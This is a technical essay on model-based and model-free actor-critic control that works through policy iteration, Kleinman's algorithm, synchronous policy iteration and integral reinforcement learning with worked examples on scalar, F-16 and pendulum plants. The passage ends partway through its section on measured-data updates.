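# Model-based and model-free actor-critic control, and what requiring known dynamics costs

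## The control problem, the actor, the critic and the drift

Actor-critic control is a family of methods in which a controller improves from experience by learning an actor and a critic at the same time. The actor is a control law, a rule that maps the current state of a machine to a command. The critic estimates the total future cost of following that law from a given state. The controller uses this estimate to change the actor, and the critic must then evaluate the new law.

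The methods belong to both control theory and reinforcement learning. Both fields build on dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's technique from the 1950s for breaking a long decision problem into a chain of short ones. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two fields then diverged. Reinforcement learning researchers worked mostly in simulators, where a fall does no damage and an algorithm can make millions of attempts. Control engineers worked on physical machines and put stability ahead of optimality.

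Some actor-critic methods compute their updates from a formula for how the machine moves when no control is applied, and others use measurements instead. It is harder to tell whether, and where, a particular controller depends on such a formula than the labels "model-based" and "model-free" suggest. Working it out takes a little optimal control theory.

### The plant and its cost

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and they often write its motion as

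$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Here $x$ is the state, the list of numbers that describes the plant at a given moment, and $u$ is the control input. The drift $f(x)$ describes how the state changes without any control input, and the input dynamics $g(x)$ describe how the control input affects the state.

A broomstick standing on end, with a motor at its foot, is a plant of this kind. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat it as an inverted pendulum, a mass $m$ at the top of a light rod of length $l$. The state consists of the angle from upright, $\theta$, and the angular velocity, $\omega$. In metres, kilograms and seconds,

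$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{bmatrix}\theta\\ \omega\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}\omega\\ \tfrac{9.81}{l}\sin\theta\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0\\ \tfrac{1}{ml^2}\end{bmatrix}u.$$

The first bracket on the right is $f$, which contains gravity. The second is $g$, which converts motor torque into angular acceleration. With the motor off, only $f$ remains, and a small lean of a one-metre rod soon starts doubling about every 0.22 seconds.

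Different physical changes affect different terms. A heavier mass changes only $g$, because mass cancels out of the gravity term. A rusty hinge adds friction, which changes only $f$. A longer rod changes both. Gammelli and colleagues list friction and contact among the effects that are hard to model accurately, and these appear mostly in the drift $f$. That is one reason so much research has tried to avoid needing a formula for $f$ in particular.

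The controller also needs an objective. The usual one is an infinite-horizon cost, a charge that accumulates for as long as the plant runs:

$$V^{\mu}(x_0) = \int_0^\infty \big(Q(x) + u^\top R\,u\big)\,dt, \qquad u = \mu(x).$$

$Q(x)$ penalises distance from the target state (taken to be zero) and $R$ penalises control effort. The value function $V^\mu$ of the control law $\mu$ gives the total cost of starting at $x_0$ and following $\mu$ forever. Reinforcement learning texts usually use rewards instead of costs, which changes only the sign.

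An infinite cost is useless for comparing control laws, so the theory covers only admissible policies. In *Online Learning Algorithms for Differential Dynamic Games and Optimal Control*, Vamvoudakis (2011) defines an admissible policy as a continuous control law that gives zero input at the target, stabilises the plant, and has finite cost from every starting state in the region of interest.

The finite-cost condition is needed because a continuous, stabilising law can still have infinite cost. For the unstable scalar plant $dx/dt = x + u$, the law $u = -kx$ gives $dx/dt = (1-k)x$, which decays exponentially for any $k$ above 1, so the cost is finite. The law $u = -x - x^3$ gives $dx/dt = -x^3$. The state still goes to zero, but only at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{2t}$, so the integral of $x^2$ diverges and the law is not admissible.

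### Policy iteration, and where the drift appears

Suppose the plant runs for an instant under an admissible law $\mu$. It incurs a small charge, and the cost still to come must fall by exactly that amount. Writing the rate of change of $V^\mu$ with the chain rule gives

$$0 = Q(x) + \mu(x)^\top R\,\mu(x) + \nabla V^{\mu}(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)\mu(x)\big).$$

This is the policy evaluation equation, which control papers also call a nonlinear Lyapunov equation. (A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory, which proves stability. The value function of an admissible law is one.) The drift $f$ appears inside the last bracket, so solving the equation as written requires knowing $f$.

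For the best possible law, the right-hand side must also be as small as any choice of $u$ can make it. That extra requirement turns the evaluation equation into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and carrying out the minimisation gives the optimal law:

$$0 = Q(x) + \nabla V^{*\top} f(x) - \tfrac14 \nabla V^{*\top} g(x)R^{-1}g(x)^\top \nabla V^{*}, \qquad u^* = -\tfrac12 R^{-1}g(x)^\top\nabla V^{*}.$$

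In principle, we can solve for $V^*$ and then read off $u^*$. There are two obstacles to this, which are best considered separately.

One obstacle is computational, because the equation is a nonlinear partial differential equation, which Vamvoudakis describes as generally difficult or impossible to solve. Brute force does not help much. As Gammelli and colleagues note of dynamic programming, a grid with $M$ values for each of $n$ state variables has $M^n$ points. With a hundred values per variable, the grid has ten thousand points for the pendulum and $10^{24}$ for a machine with twelve state variables. The other obstacle is that the equation contains both $f$ and $g$, which must be known. Learning is worthwhile even with a perfect model, because the computational obstacle remains. Vamvoudakis's main algorithm assumes that $f$ and $g$ are known exactly and uses learning to address only that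 obstacle.

Policy iteration deals with the computational obstacle by splitting the problem in two. Ronald Howard proposed it in 1960 for decision problems with random transitions, according to the history in Lee and Sutton (2017), in *Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space*, and control theorists soon had versions for differential equations. Start from an admissible law $\mu_0$ and repeat two steps:

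1. Evaluation: solve the policy evaluation equation for the cost $V^{\mu_i}$ of the current law.
2. Improvement: set $\mu_{i+1}(x) = -\tfrac12 R^{-1}g(x)^\top\nabla V^{\mu_i}(x)$.

For a fixed law, the evaluation equation is linear in $V$, so it is far easier to solve than the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Under the standard assumptions, every new law is admissible, none has a higher cost than the one before, and the sequence converges to the optimum.

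The drift $f$ matters only in the evaluation step. The improvement step minimises an expression over $u$, and the term containing $f$ does not depend on $u$, so $f$ has no effect on the minimiser. The input dynamics still do. Removing the drift from an actor-critic method therefore concerns the critic.

In an actor-critic controller, approximations stand in for the exact solutions. The critic is typically a weighted sum of chosen functions, $\hat V(x) = \hat W^\top\phi(x)$, and learning means adjusting the weights $\hat W$. An approximate critic will not satisfy the evaluation equation exactly. The amount left over is the Bellman error:

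$$e = Q(x) + u^\top R\,u + \hat W^\top\nabla\phi(x)\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big).$$

A learning rule that reduces $e$ by computing it from this formula needs a value for $f(x)$ at every step, so it is a drift-evaluating update.

The alternative, roughly, is to let the plant move, measure the cost over a time interval, and compare the critic's estimates at its start and end. Vrabie and Lewis, in *Adaptive Optimal Control Algorithm for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems Based on Policy Iteration* (2008), removed the need for $f$ this way. They still needed $g$ for the improvement step, and called the result "only partially model free". A data-only update evaluates neither $f$ nor $g$.

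### The linear case, with numbers

When the plant is linear, $dx/dt = Ax + Bu$, and the cost is quadratic, $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$, all of this reduces to matrix algebra. The matrix $A$ plays the part of the drift and $B$ that of the input dynamics. The problem is then the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Its value function is $x^\top Px$, its optimal law is $u = -Kx$ with $K = R^{-1}B^\top P$, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation becomes the algebraic Riccati equation:

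$$A^\top P + PA - PBR^{-1}B^\top P + Q = 0.$$

Policy iteration in this setting is Kleinman's algorithm, which dates from 1968. For a given gain $K_j$, solve

$$(A-BK_j)^\top P_j + P_j(A-BK_j) + Q + K_j^\top RK_j = 0,$$

then set $K_{j+1} = R^{-1}B^\top P_j$. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy*, restate what Kleinman's result guarantees. If the first gain stabilises the plant then so does every later one, the cost matrix never increases from one step to the next, and both gain and cost converge to the optimum.

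The scalar plant $dx/dt = ax + u$ with $a = 1$ and both cost weights equal to 1 shows the algorithm at work. The Riccati equation is $2p - p^2 + 1 = 0$. Its positive root is $p = 1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.414$, which is also the optimal gain. Kleinman's evaluation step for a gain $k$ reads $2(a-k)p + 1 + k^2 = 0$, or

$$p = \frac{1+k^2}{2(k-a)}.$$

The improvement step sets the next gain equal to $p$. Starting from gain 2, the first pass gives $5/2 = 2.5$, the second gives $7.25/3 \approx 2.417$, and the third agrees with $1+\sqrt2$ to five decimal places. Kleinman's algorithm converges this quickly because it is Newton's method applied to the Riccati equation. For this plant, each new error equals the old error squared, divided by $2(k-1)$. The possible improvement is small here, since gain 2 has a cost of 2.5 from a starting state of 1, about 3.6 per cent more than the optimum.

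The number $a$ appears in the formula for $p$ and nowhere else, so here the whole question of known dynamics comes down to one number in one denominator. (What happens when that number is wrong is a subject for later.)

Newton's method usually needs a first guess near the solution. Kleinman's version needs no guess at $P$ and can start from any stabilising feedback, as *A Newton–Kleinman Iteration for Infinite-Dimensional Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2026) notes. But the feedback must be stabilising. With a gain of 0.5 on the scalar plant, the state grows without limit, so the true cost is infinite. The formula nevertheless returns $p = -1.25$, which is impossible because the cost can't be negative. If the user continues, the arithmetic never breaks down to warn them of the problem, and the gains run $-1.25$, $-0.57$, $-0.42$, settling at $1-\sqrt2 \approx -0.414$. This is the other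 root of the Riccati equation, and it makes the plant more unstable than it was with no control.

This requirement is circular for methods that aim to do without a model. Lee and Sutton call it "quite contradictory" for a partially model-free method, since finding a stabilising law without the dynamics is hard or even impossible. Wu and Zhu likewise object that constructing and certifying the first gain may take precisely the information the method was meant to avoid. On the scalar plant, one can simply pick a very large gain, but that is not generally possible with several interacting states or a motor that saturates.

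Value iteration avoids the need for an initial stabilising gain by starting from a guess at the cost, though Wu and Zhu point out that it may converge more slowly and usually needs careful step sizes. They propose evaluating the cost over a finite horizon first. Even an unstable plant accumulates only a finite cost in finite time, so any bounded control law can be evaluated. As the horizon lengthens, the optimal gain at its start approaches a stabilising one. On the scalar plant with no terminal cost, a horizon of 0.5 gives a gain of about 0.76, which is too small to stabilise the plant, while a horizon of 1 gives a sufficient gain of about 1.69. Wu and Zhu apply this procedure to an artificially less stable version of the plant, to gain a safety margin, and compute the result from recorded data. They then test the gain, again from data, before using it to start ordinary policy iteration.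 Policy iteration can therefore be used without knowing a stabilising gain in advance, but this requires extra steps and data from a plant that nobody yet knows how to stabilise.

### Persistence of excitation

A critic with several weights cannot learn them all from a plant that always does the same thing. Suppose the critic is $w_1x_1^2 + w_2x_2^2$ and the two state variables happen to move in step, with $x_1 = x_2$ throughout. The data then determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ and say nothing about how to divide it. Persistence of excitation is the requirement that rules this out: the signals used for learning must keep varying enough to determine every unknown weight. Formally, for a signal vector $\sigma(t)$, there must be positive constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $T$ such that at every time $t$

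$$\beta_1 I \;\le\; \int_t^{t+T}\sigma(\tau)\,\sigma(\tau)^\top d\tau \;\le\; \beta_2 I.$$

The lower bound is the important part because it ensures that the data provide information about every combination of weights in every window of length $T$. In Vamvoudakis's algorithm, $\sigma$ is a normalised version of the rate at which the critic's functions $\phi$ change along the trajectory.

Good control works against this condition, because the faster the controller brings the state to rest, the sooner the data stop providing information. Under gain 2 the scalar plant's state decays as $e^{-t}$, and within five seconds $x^2$ has fallen below a ten-thousandth of its starting value. Vrabie and Lewis say that with their method, once the plant has reached equilibrium, the operator has to excite it again and begin a new experiment from the latest control law.

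Excitation can be a problem even for methods that use a model. Vamvoudakis assumes that $f$ and $g$ are known but still needs the excitation condition to prove that the critic converges, because knowing the dynamics does not give him the value function, which his critic has to learn along the plant's own trajectory.

### Where a model can enter a controller

A controller can rely on a model in at least four places: the update rule, an identifier, a simulator used for training, and a safety filter. "Model-free" usually describes only the update rule, so a model-free controller can still depend on a model elsewhere, sometimes heavily.

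The update rule depends on a model when it evaluates the Bellman error from a formula for $f$, as above. An identifier is a component that estimates the plant's dynamics from data while the controller runs. Indirect adaptive control uses such an estimate to design the controller, for instance by solving a Riccati equation. No engineer has to write down $f$ in advance, but the update still evaluates an estimate of $f$. Reinforcement learning therefore classes the method as model-based, though a control engineer may also correctly describe it as a method for unknown dynamics.

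The terms "model-based" and "model-free" are most confusing when a simulator is involved. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes learning from scratch on the real system as likely to be highly unsafe and time-consuming, which is why researchers train in simulation first. It also treats access to a simulator as access to a dynamics model of the real system. But Vernade and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat the simulator as part of the environment, so they still call an algorithm "model-free" when it is trained entirely in simulation. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) reports that most model-free learning for soft robot arms is done this way. Other papers use the terms differently. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper on robot exploration, discusses physics simulators and learned dynamics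 models together under model-based policy optimisation.

A control law learned by a model-free algorithm still depends on the drift it was trained with. Vernade and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard model-free actor-critic algorithm, on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. It learned to run after about 200,000 steps. They then froze the control law and halved the damping in all six joints, as fresh lubricant might, and performance dropped drastically. Damping is part of the drift. Although the algorithm never evaluated a formula for the drift, the control law it produced was fitted to the particular one programmed into the simulator.

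Vernade and colleagues also describe the line between model-based and model-free methods as "not always sharp". Many model-free algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, and one can regard the buffer as a crude model made of raw data. That seems partly right, but recorded transitions come from whatever system produced them, so a buffer filled on the real plant, unlike a simulator, cannot carry a modeller's mistaken assumption about friction.

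A safety filter changes the actor's command when a condition for staying in the safe set would fail. To check that condition, it has to predict where the command will take the plant. Other safety methods also need some way to predict the effects of commands. *C-STEP* (2026), a safe-learning method for mobile agents, doesn't need the differentiable dynamics that various other safe methods use, but it does need a simulator to try out short trajectories. The paper therefore places it between model-free and model-based learning. The scalar plant shows why prediction is hard to avoid. Suppose the state must never exceed 1. At $x = 1$ the rate of change is $a + u$, so the filter must enforce $u \le -a$. The actor may have learned its gain from measurements alone, but the filter still needs a value for $a$, or at least an upper bound on it.

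## Actor-critic updates that evaluate the drift

Ordinary policy iteration updates the critic and the actor in turn, whereas synchronous policy iteration updates both continuously while the plant runs. Vamvoudakis and Lewis named the method in *Online Synchronous Policy Iteration Method for Optimal Control* (2009). A journal paper followed in 2010, and Vamvoudakis's 2011 thesis gives the full derivation. The method assumes exact formulas for $f$ and $g$.

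### The critic's update

As before, the critic is $\hat W_c^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ contains $N$ basis functions. For a plant with two state variables, these might be $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. If the true cost is smooth, some ideal weights $W$ approximate both the cost and its gradient on a bounded region, with an error that shrinks as $N$ grows. The goal of learning is to move $\hat W_c$ towards $W$.

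The part of the Bellman error that multiplies the weights is a vector called the regressor, $\sigma$:

$$\sigma = \nabla\phi(x)\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big), \qquad e = \hat W_c^\top\sigma + Q(x) + u^\top R\,u.$$

The regressor is the rate at which the basis functions change as the plant moves. It contains the drift $f(x)$, so the controller must evaluate $f(x)$ at every instant.

Plain gradient descent on $e^2/2$ would move the weights in the direction $-\sigma e$. Vamvoudakis shrinks that step when $\sigma$ is large:

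$$\frac{d\hat W_c}{dt} = -a_1\,\frac{\sigma}{(1+\sigma^\top\sigma)^2}\;e,$$

where $a_1$ is a learning rate. The more usual normalisation divides by $1+\sigma^\top\sigma$ without squaring it. Here the stability proof needs the square, because $\sigma$ appears twice, once in front and once inside $e$, and both copies have to stay bounded.

For the scalar plant $dx/dt = x + u$, with the single basis function $x^2$ and a fixed gain of 2, the regressor is $-2x^2$ and the Bellman error is $(5-2w)x^2$. The law therefore moves the weight $w$ towards 2.5, the cost that Kleinman's evaluation step gives in one calculation. But the weight may never reach 2.5, because its speed falls roughly as $x^4$ while the state itself decays as $e^{-t}$. From a starting state of 1, it covers only 18 per cent of the distance in total with a learning rate of 1, and 86 per cent with a learning rate of 10.

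With several weights there is also the matter of direction. For a fixed admissible law, the weight error $\tilde W_c = W - \hat W_c$ obeys

$$\frac{d\tilde W_c}{dt} = -a_1\,\bar\sigma\bar\sigma^\top\tilde W_c + a_1\,\bar\sigma\,\frac{\varepsilon_H}{1+\sigma^\top\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{\sigma}{1+\sigma^\top\sigma}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_H$ is the Bellman error that remains even with the ideal weights, because the basis functions cannot represent the cost exactly. At any instant, the first term shrinks the weight error only along the direction $\bar\sigma$. Persistence of excitation makes $\bar\sigma$ sweep through all directions. Vamvoudakis proves that under this condition the weights converge exponentially to a neighbourhood of $W$ whose size is proportional to the bound on $\varepsilon_H$.

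### The actor's update

The actor has the form of the improvement step in policy iteration, but with weights of its own:

$$u = -\tfrac12 R^{-1}g(x)^\top\nabla\phi(x)^\top\hat W_a.$$

Computing the command therefore takes $g$ but not $f$. Ordinary policy iteration would copy the critic's weights into the actor once the critic had finished. In the synchronous version the critic never finishes, so the actor's weights follow it by a separate law:

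$$\frac{d\hat W_a}{dt} = -a_2\Big\{F_2\hat W_a - F_1\bar\sigma^\top\hat W_c - \tfrac14 D(x)\,\hat W_a\,m(x)^\top\hat W_c\Big\},$$

with $D = \nabla\phi\, gR^{-1}g^\top\nabla\phi^\top$ and $m = \sigma/(1+\sigma^\top\sigma)^2$. $F_1$ and $F_2$ are tuning gains.

The $F_2$ term pulls the actor's weights towards zero, and the $F_1$ term pushes them by an amount that depends on the critic. The last term, a product of actor weights and critic weights, comes from the stability proof. Vamvoudakis adds the value function, the squared critic error and the squared actor error into one energy-like function and differentiates it. Some of the resulting terms have no definite sign. The controller can compute everything that multiplies the actor's error in one group of these terms, so the actor law includes a term that cancels the group exactly. The $F_1$ and $F_2$ terms then have to outweigh the remaining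 terms.

Because $\bar\sigma$ and $m$ both contain $f$, the drift also affects how the actor adapts, which it does not do in exact policy iteration.

Under the law as printed, the actor's weights decay towards zero when the state rests at the target, even if they were optimal. This happens because $\sigma$ and $D$ are both zero there for quadratic basis functions, so only the $F_2$ term remains.

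### What the theorem guarantees

Vamvoudakis's main theorem assumes that some control law can stabilise the plant, that $f$ and $g$ are well behaved, and that the value function is smooth and positive away from the target. It also requires that the normalised regressor $\bar\sigma$ be persistently exciting, that the number of basis functions exceed a threshold $N_0$, and that the tuning gains make a matrix $M$ positive definite.

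Under these conditions, the state, the critic's weight error and the actor's weight error are all uniformly ultimately bounded, meaning that each enters a bounded region after a finite time and stays there. This is a substantial result because the actor, critic and plant all affect one another, yet nothing diverges during learning.

The theorem's guarantee is still weaker than convergence to the optimal controller. In the proof, the bound on the final region includes a term with $F_2$ times the ideal weights, which does not shrink as basis functions are added. This term comes from the actor's pull towards zero. The theorem also does not limit the cost incurred during learning or keep the state within limits set by the designer.

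The conditions are also hard to check. The theorem establishes that a threshold $N_0$ exists but doesn't give its value for a particular plant. The matrix $M$ contains the ideal weights, which the algorithm is supposed to find, so choosing the gains properly requires at least an upper bound on those weights. For a closely related two-player algorithm, Vamvoudakis suggests assuming such an upper bound and making $F_2$ much larger than $F_1$. This helps with $M$ but also enlarges the $F_2$ term in the bound.

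Persistence of excitation is the most awkward of the conditions because, as *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026) points out, a designer cannot enforce it in advance and generally cannot verify it from the data as they arrive. With a known model, a designer can get around this by computing Bellman errors at states the plant has not visited, which a later section discusses. In practice, engineers excite the plant deliberately, without a guarantee that the condition will hold. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) has a similar boundedness theorem for its weight errors, and meets the excitation condition by making the aircraft follow a sinusoidal reference and injecting a disturbance into the actuator.

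A polynomial critic needs polynomial functions of an exciting signal to be exciting too. Karg, Köpf and colleagues (2021), in *Excitation for Adaptive Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems in Differential Games*, note that there is little theory on when this holds. They derive conditions on the state and design an input to meet them. In a simulated game between controllers, this input gave faster convergence than ordinary probing noise. Ochoa and Poveda (2022), in *Accelerated Continuous-Time Approximate Dynamic Programming via Data-Assisted Hybrid Control*, replace the condition on the live signal with a requirement that past recorded data be rich enough. They also add momentum to the updates to speed up learning.

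### The F-16 simulation

Vamvoudakis tested the method on a linear model of an F-16 fighter with three state variables: angle of attack, pitch rate and elevator deflection. The input is the voltage to the elevator actuator.

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \begin{bmatrix}-1.01887 & 0.90506 & -0.00215\\ 0.82225 & -1.07741 & -0.17555\\ 0 & 0 & -1\end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}u$$

$Q$ and $R$ are identity matrices. Since the plant is linear and the cost quadratic, the Riccati equation gives the exact solution for comparison. Small probing noise on the control input provided the excitation.

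| Entry of $P$ | Optimal | Critic after 800 s |
|---|---|---|
| $P_{11}$ | 1.4245 | 1.4279 |
| $P_{12}$ | 1.1682 | 1.1612 |
| $P_{13}$ | −0.1352 | −0.1366 |
| $P_{22}$ | 1.4349 | 1.4462 |
| $P_{23}$ | −0.1501 | −0.1480 |
| $P_{33}$ | 0.4329 | 0.4317 |

Substituting the optimal matrix into the Riccati equation leaves a remainder of about 0.0001 in each entry, which confirms the signs in the plant matrix. The learned weights are all within 1.5 per cent of the optimum. The noise stopped after about 750 seconds, once the weights had settled, and the state then stayed close to zero.

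The table lists entries of $P$, but the cost $x^\top Px$ contains $2P_{12}x_1x_2$, so a critic with the basis function $x_1x_2$ needs a weight of $2P_{12}$. The actor formula uses the entries of $P$ without doubling the cross terms. Anyone who reproduces the run with the formula as printed will halve the feedback from angle of attack and pitch rate, though the extra cost on this plant is small.

Vamvoudakis also reports that the actor's weights ended up equal to the critic's. This is a stronger result than the theorem guarantees, and it is hard to reconcile with the printed actor law, which would have pulled the weights towards zero once the aircraft had settled. Perhaps adaptation was stopped at the same time as the noise.

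The example is easy because the plant is stable without control. Its eigenvalues are about −0.19, −1 and −1.91, so zero feedback is already an admissible policy. Zero feedback also performs fairly well. Its cost is 3.7 per cent above the optimum for an initial disturbance in angle of attack alone, and 24 per cent above for one in elevator deflection alone. A poor actor could do little harm, so the run is weak evidence that the extra terms in the actor law can stabilise an unstable plant.

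It was also slow, taking 800 seconds, or nearly 150 times the time constant of the plant's slowest mode (about 5.4 seconds). A two-player version of the algorithm, with a wind gust acting as an opponent, took only 300 seconds, and Vamvoudakis concludes that the critic learns faster when it has an opponent. I would rely less on this comparison than Vamvoudakis does, since noise entered through two channels instead of one, and the critic's main weights were still 3 to 5 per cent from their targets.

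In the harder, nonlinear example, Vamvoudakis first chose the value function $\tfrac12x_1^2 + x_2^2$, then built a two-state plant for which it is exact. Without control the plant is unstable, and small deviations grow at a rate of about 3.9 per second. After 80 seconds the critic's weights on $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ were 0.5017, −0.0020 and 1.0008, against true values of 0.5, 0 and 1. However, the basis functions could represent this value function exactly, and a designer facing a new nonlinear plant cannot count on that.

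### The backpropagated adaptive critic

A much older design works in discrete time steps. Werbos, in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, traces it to a PhD proposal of the early 1970s. It has three networks: an actor, a critic, and a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The actor changes its weights $W_a$ to reduce the critic's estimate $\hat J$ of the cost from the next state onwards, which requires the chain rule:

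$$\frac{\partial \hat J(x_{t+1})}{\partial W_a} = \frac{\partial \hat J}{\partial x_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial u_t}\cdot\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial W_a}.$$

The critic supplies the left-hand factor and the actor the right-hand one. The middle factor, the derivative of the next state with respect to the action, has to come from the model. Backpropagation passes the critic's gradient back through the model to the actor.

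Werbos notes that the design is almost identical to a standard form of indirect adaptive control, with the critic in place of the next step's tracking error. A fishing example illustrates why this replacement matters. A fisherman who misses the monthly quota can meet the next one by fishing harder, but this depletes the stock, so the following month requires still more fishing, until the fish die out. Reducing the next step's error makes things worse later, and a good critic would include that later harm in its estimate.

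The model requirement differs from that of synchronous policy iteration. Over a very short time step $h$, the derivative of the next state with respect to the action is approximately $h\,g(x)$, so the actor needs only the input dynamics. Over a longer step, the drift changes the action's effect before the step ends. On the scalar plant with $h = 0.1$, the derivative is 0.105 instead of 0.1 because of the drift. The critic can learn without any model by comparing its current estimate with the cost of one step plus its estimate at the next measured state.

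Werbos observes that with a single state variable, the actor needs only the sign of the middle factor, because the factor's size only changes the effective learning rate. With several state variables, the relative sizes determine which way the actor should move.

Jameson (1990), in *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, tested the design on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that must balance a hinged pole without running off its track. The model was a neural network, trained on 1,000 steps of random actions and then frozen. A second version had no model and instead gave the critic the action as an extra input, so that the gradient could reach the actor directly. At 17 control updates per second, the version with a model succeeded in 14 of 30 runs, after an average of 35,500 steps. The version without one succeeded in 11 of 30, after an average of 120,000. Learning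 with the model therefore took far fewer steps but was only slightly more reliable. At 50 updates per second, the version with a model succeeded in only 6 of 30 runs, which Jameson attributes to the critic having to predict further ahead.

### What a learner gains when the model is known

Learning has no advantage on the F-16 plant, because a computer can solve the three-state Riccati equation in a fraction of a second without probing noise. Learning is useful for nonlinear plants, where an exact solution usually can't be found. Synchronous policy iteration finds an approximate solution while the plant runs, and only around the states the plant visits, so it doesn't need a grid over the whole state space.

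An engineer with a model can also approximate the solution before the plant starts. Fotiadis and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Learning Framework to Solve the Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control Problem*, do this with a physics-informed neural network, which is trained to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points. Applying such a network directly to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is risky because the equation usually has several solutions, like the two roots found earlier for the scalar plant. They instead train on the finite-horizon version, which has a unique solution, and prove that this solution approaches the infinite-horizon one as the horizon grows. Their method needs no stabilising policy to start from, but they acknowledge that training is not strictly guaranteed to converge.

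Other offline methods keep policy iteration and use a network for each evaluation step. In *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations via policy iterations*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested one such method on linear-quadratic problems with five and ten state variables, and on a pendulum and a cart-pole. *Generalized Policy Iteration for Optimal Control in Continuous Time* (2019) also assumes known dynamics but allows an arbitrary initial policy and plants in which the control does not enter linearly.

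*Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2025) considers offline training on a bounded region without reliable values at its edge. In this setting, a critic that nearly satisfies the equation may still be far from the true cost, because other functions can also satisfy it inside the region.

For a fixed plant with an accurate model, the offline route still looks better to me on most counts.

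When training offline, the designer can choose the training states freely, discard a run that goes wrong, and test the finished controller before it controls real hardware. Werbos mentions that in aerospace, freezing a controller before flight can also make government approval easier to get. Synchronous policy iteration can run offline too, as it did in the F-16 example, which was a simulation.

Learning on the running plant makes more sense when the problem changes in a way the model can follow, such as a new cost function or a measured change in mass, and there is no time to retrain. Stability is then the main concern. *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints* (Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif, 2026) starts from a stabilising controller and a Lyapunov function that the designer already has. The critic and actor learn online, but the actor may only choose commands that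 make the Lyapunov function fall at nearly the rate the original controller guarantees. The state therefore converges to a small region around the target even if the critic is poor. In simulation, the learned controller had a lower cost than the original one from a range of starting states. However, the constraint changes the problem being solved, and Göhrt and colleagues note that no general relation between the solutions of the constrained and original problems is known without strong assumptions.

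*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) uses the critic as the Lyapunov function and adapts it so that its value keeps decreasing. In simulation, the method swung up and balanced a cart-pole with limited force, without switching to a separate balancing controller. The method relies on a model and on a Riccati solution near the upright position, and the paper describes it as "neither model-free nor independent of design choices". The paper does not claim that the critic converges to the optimal cost.

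When a learner computes $\sigma$ from a formula, it uses the running plant only to get the states at which to evaluate that formula. The Bellman error does not use the plant's actual motion from one state to the next, so if the formula for $f$ is wrong, the critic learns the value function of a different plant.

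## Actor-critic updates that use measured data in place of the drift

The change in a system's state over an interval includes the effect of the drift $f$, so a controller can measure the state at the start and end of the interval instead of using a formula for $f$. Vrabie and Lewis built a critic on such measurements. Later methods also replaced the input dynamics $g$ with measured data, so that neither $f$ nor $g$ has to be known.

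### The integral Bellman equation

Write $c(x,u) = Q(x) + u^\top R\,u$ for the rate at which cost accumulates. Under an admissible law $\mu$, the total cost from the current state is the cost over the next $T$ seconds plus the cost from wherever the plant is by then:

$$V^\mu(x(t)) = \int_t^{t+T} c\big(x,\mu(x)\big)\,d\tau + V^\mu(x(t+T)).$$

This is the integral Bellman equation, and policy iteration that uses it for the evaluation step is called integral reinforcement learning. The equation contains neither $f$ nor $g$. It is exact for any $T$, so unlike a discretisation step, $T$ does not have to be small.

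Vrabie and Lewis prove that the integral equation has exactly the same solution as the differential policy evaluation equation, so only the true cost satisfies it. One direction of the proof is easy. By the differential equation, $V^\mu$ falls at the rate $c$ along every trajectory, and integrating this from $t$ to $t+T$ gives the integral equation.

Conversely, suppose that a second smooth function $\bar V$, also zero at the target, satisfies the integral equation. Then $\bar V$ also falls at the rate $c$, so the difference between $\bar V$ and $V^\mu$ is constant along any trajectory. Every trajectory ends at the target, where both functions are zero, so the difference is zero along the whole trajectory.

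If the integral equation holds for arbitrarily short intervals, it follows immediately that $\bar V$ falls at the rate $c$. If it holds for a single fixed $T$, adding it over $N$ successive intervals shows that $\bar V(x(t))$ equals the cost over $NT$ seconds plus $\bar V(x(t+NT))$. As $N$ grows, the last term goes to zero, so $\bar V(x(t))$ equals the total cost, which is $V^\mu(x(t))$ by definition.

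The argument needs a stabilising control law whether it uses measured data or Kleinman's formula. With a gain of 0.5, which does not stabilise the scalar plant, both give an impossible cost of $-1.25$.

### How the plant replaces the formula

With a critic $\hat W^\top\phi(x)$, the integral equation involves the change in the basis functions over the interval. By the chain rule,

$$\phi(x(t+T)) - \phi(x(t)) = \int_t^{t+T}\nabla\phi(x)\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\,d\tau = \int_t^{t+T}\sigma\,d\tau.$$

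The right-hand side is the regressor $\sigma$ of the drift-evaluating update, added up over time, but the left-hand side requires only two measurements of the state. The same identity links the errors that the two kinds of critic try to reduce:

$$E = \int_t^{t+T} c(x,u)\,d\tau + \hat W^\top\big[\phi(x(t+T)) - \phi(x(t))\big] = \int_t^{t+T} e\,d\tau.$$

If the formula for $f$ is exact, the integral critic's error $E$ is the ordinary Bellman error $e$ accumulated over the interval. A wrong formula makes $e$ wrong, but $E$ still describes the real plant.

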